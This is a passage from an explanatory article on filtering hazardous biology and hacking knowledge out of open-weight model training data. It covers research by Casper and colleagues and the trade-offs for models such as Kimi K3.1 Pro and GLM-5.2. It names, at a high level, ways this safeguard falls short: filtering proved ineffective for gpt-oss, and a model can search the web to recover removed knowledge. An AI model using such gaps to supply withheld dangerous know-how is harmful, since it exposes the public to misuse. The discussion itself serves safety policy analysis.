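Filtering doesn't take much computing power. Casper and colleagues cited one method that used less than 1% of what was needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. But filtering doesn't always work, and they concluded from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss that it had been ineffective for that model. The research so far suggests that removing an entire field of science works better than removing a niche topic, and that filtering does little to prevent simpler behaviour such as abusive language. A model that can search the web may also be able to look up some of what its developer left out.

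For biology, filtering is still the most promising compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Few people need a general-purpose model that knows how to make viruses more dangerous, and those who do could apply for access to a closed one. Filtering is harder for hacking because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues considered it an open question whether filtering could separate the two. When Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, it presumably also made the model worse at helping defenders find flaws. If Z.AI had done the same thoroughly enough to GLM-5.2, the retailers might have been safer, but the model would have been less useful to Hugging Face for reading its attacker's log.
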